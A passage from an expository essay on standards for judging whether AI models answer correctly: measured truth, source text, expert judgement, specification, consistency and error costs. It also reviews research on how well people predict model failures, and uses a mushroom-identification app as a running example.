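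The Müller-Lyer illusion affected an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 99% as much as it affects people. However, only outward-pointing fins misled the model, whereas inward-pointing fins mislead people too. The model was apparently counting part of the fins as part of the line, and most of the effect disappeared when Chen moved the fins 24 pixels away. A model can therefore make an error about as large as the human one without generalising as people do.

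### What else could fix the right answer

The defender of the human standard has answered these cases by relying on the animal in front of the camera, a decision about what a diagnosis may depend on, and a ruler. It may be simpler to use such things directly as O.

**Measured truth** needs a procedure that doesn't depend on the people or models under test. Judging a joke involves nothing to measure, and a measurement may cover only part of the question, as when a test for one toxin passes a mushroom that contains another. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked common benchmarks by hand and found that wrong labels and bad questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors on most of them, and 93% on one. Human judgement was useful here for correcting O, although it wasn't O itself.

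For summaries, **the source text** can serve as O, as it did for Peters and Chin-Yee. This standard requires only the text and a way to compare claims, but a summary that repeats an unjustified claim from the source still passes.

**Expert judgement** is a useful standard only if someone has checked the experts' earlier answers and the experts have enough information about the case. A mycologist holding a mushroom can smell it, cut it open and look at its spores. With only a photograph, she may be unable to identify it, just as a radiologist can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

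Developers can also write a **specification**, which has the advantage that others can read it and object. Its wording has to cover the cases the model will meet. If the specification for a mushroom app defines "edible" as "safe for a healthy adult to eat", the developers still have to decide what the app should answer about species that are safe only when cooked. A specification can also be clear but wrong. If it lists a species as edible and doctors later find that the species damages the kidneys, an app that follows the list endangers its users even though its answers are correct by the specification.

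**Consistency**, or agreement across equivalent inputs, can be tested without knowing the right answers. If a model answers two equivalent questions differently, at least one answer is wrong. If a tester finds disagreement in 8% of such pairs, at least 4% of the answers are wrong, though the tester can't tell which. Combining this check with an answer key makes a stricter test. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that on instructions about word count, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88%, and Qwen3-32B's from 83% to 40%, when the model had to succeed on every prompt in a set of closely related prompts.

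However, consistency alone reveals only undergeneralisation, since an app that calls everything edible is consistent. Somebody also has to decide which inputs are equivalent. Turning a photograph of a mushroom upside down doesn't change the species, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Adding a list of pairs that should get *different* answers would reveal some overgeneralisation, but whoever writes that list already knows a good deal about O.

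The **expected cost of errors** lets a tester give more weight to the mistakes that do more harm. Suppose that calling a poisonous mushroom edible costs 1,000 units, that calling an edible one poisonous costs 1, and that declining to answer costs 0.2, because the user has to ask someone else. If the probability that the mushroom is edible is p, the expected costs are

- 1,000 × (1 − p) for answering "edible"
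- p for answering "poisonous"
- 0.2 for declining to answer.

The app should answer "edible" only if p is above 99.98%, answer "poisonous" if p is below 20%, and otherwise decline. This resembles the scoring rule for abstention discussed earlier, but each kind of mistake has a different penalty.

The method works only if the app's probabilities are calibrated, which is hard to check at such low error rates. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.02% of its "edible" answers are wrong, a tester would need to see about 15,000 correct ones in a row. Someone also has to decide how many lost meals are as bad as a death. And the tester has to know which answers were errors before adding up the harm from them, so O still has to come from one of the other standards.

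### Whether users can predict the model

A model may be right most of the time and still be hard to use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to reliable and unreliable areas lying close together, so users can't tell which one they are in. One might therefore want a model's failures to occur where people expect them.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people form expectations of a model's performance. Its **human generalisation function**, b(x | x′, f), is how likely a person thinks it is that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its answer to another question x′. The function describes how people generalise *about* a model. A person who sees a chatbot solve a physics problem may expect it to manage simple arithmetic too, but infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese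 literature.

These expectations matter because they influence what people use a model for. If h(x | f) is the share of uses that involve question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the model's accuracy in use is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x)

A model that is at least as good as another on every question, and better on some, can still have lower accuracy in use. In one of their examples, the first model can do only arithmetic, and the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic. They assume that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The first model is then right every time, and the second is right two thirds of the time.

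In their survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so they used a program to find pairs that were more likely to lead to one. They then trained a small language model to predict people's expectations and compared the predicted expectations with the answers of eight models.

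Vafa and colleagues give a model b points for each question it answers right and α × (1 − b) for each it answers wrong, then divide its total by the highest possible total. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored best of the eight models, with 0.569. At a threshold of 99%, where mistakes are very harmful, it scored worst, with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca 7B scored best, with 0.392. The researchers conclude that large models can create false confidence.

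This result doesn't show that relying on GPT-4 did more harm than relying on a weak model, because the score hardly reflects how *many* questions each model fails. With a threshold of 99%, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and because of the division it is close to the average of 1 − b over those questions. On average, people would thus have given both models a slightly over 60% chance of success on questions that the models went on to fail. The gap between the models is also small for an estimate from 500 sampled pairs, so the result suggests only that GPT-4's failures were no easier to foresee than a weak model's.

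Other evidence suggests that people do misjudge what AI can do. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants in the same project were good at predicting whether a person who had answered one question would manage a related one, but much worse at predicting this for language models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they aren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people overestimate how similar GPT-4o's choices are to human ones.

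One explanation, from Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), is that people assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. ChatGPT's success on 414 school maths problems was unrelated to how hard people found them, but participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. In another experiment, the AI was better than people at one of two types of problem and worse at the other, so participants did best to use it only for the first. After 60 rounds of practice, 34% still chose it for both when it had a name and a human manner, but only 15% did when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

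They also showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some were understandable misreadings of the question, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which one to buy, and others were stranger. After the stranger ones, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the understandable ones, although other parents had rated both kinds equally useless.

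Later results are mixed. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that models generally do better on questions that people find easy, but that even larger models had no range of easy questions on which users could rely on their answers. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People used it less when they saw more mistakes, but mistakes on easy diagrams didn't put them off significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people treat mistakes on easy tasks as especially revealing, though the effect may depend on the task or be too small for this experiment to detect.

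One argument for the human standard is that it makes models predictable, as in the earlier example of the car that brakes where a human driver would. But predictability can't replace O, since one has to know the right answer to tell whether the model failed. Aiming for predictability can also lead developers to make the wrong changes. The developers of the second mathematics model could make it more predictable by removing its ability to do multivariable calculus, but it would be better to tell users about the gap. The black-box result suggests that making a model seem *less* human can sometimes help users too.

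### The mushroom app under four standards

Suppose a layperson uses the photographs to judge the mushroom app's four answers in the first section's table. A mycologist examines the photographed objects, a laboratory tests them for mushroom toxins, and a tester checks whether the app gives the same answer for different photographs of the same object.

| Photograph | App | Layperson | Expert | Toxicity test | Consistency check |
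|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible mushroom, dry day | edible | correct | correct | correct | conflicts with the rain photograph |
| The same mushroom in the rain | poisonous | undergeneralisation | undergeneralisation | undergeneralisation | conflicts with the dry photograph |
| A poisonous lookalike | edible | correct | overgeneralisation | overgeneralisation | no error found |
| A painted wooden mushroom | edible | overgeneralisation | overgeneralisation | correct | no error found |

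The problem with rain shows up under all four standards, although the consistency check can't show which of the two answers is wrong. The laboratory misses the problem with the painted mushroom because it tests for the wrong thing and finds no toxins, while the layperson notices the brush marks. Under the weights suggested above, the mistake about the lookalike is a thousand times as bad as the one about rain.

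The poisonous lookalike fools the layperson as well as the app, so she would judge the app's most dangerous answer, that the mushroom is edible, to be correct. If she also decided which photographs were equivalent for the consistency check, she would pair the lookalike with the edible mushroom, and an app that correctly called the lookalike poisonous would fail the check.
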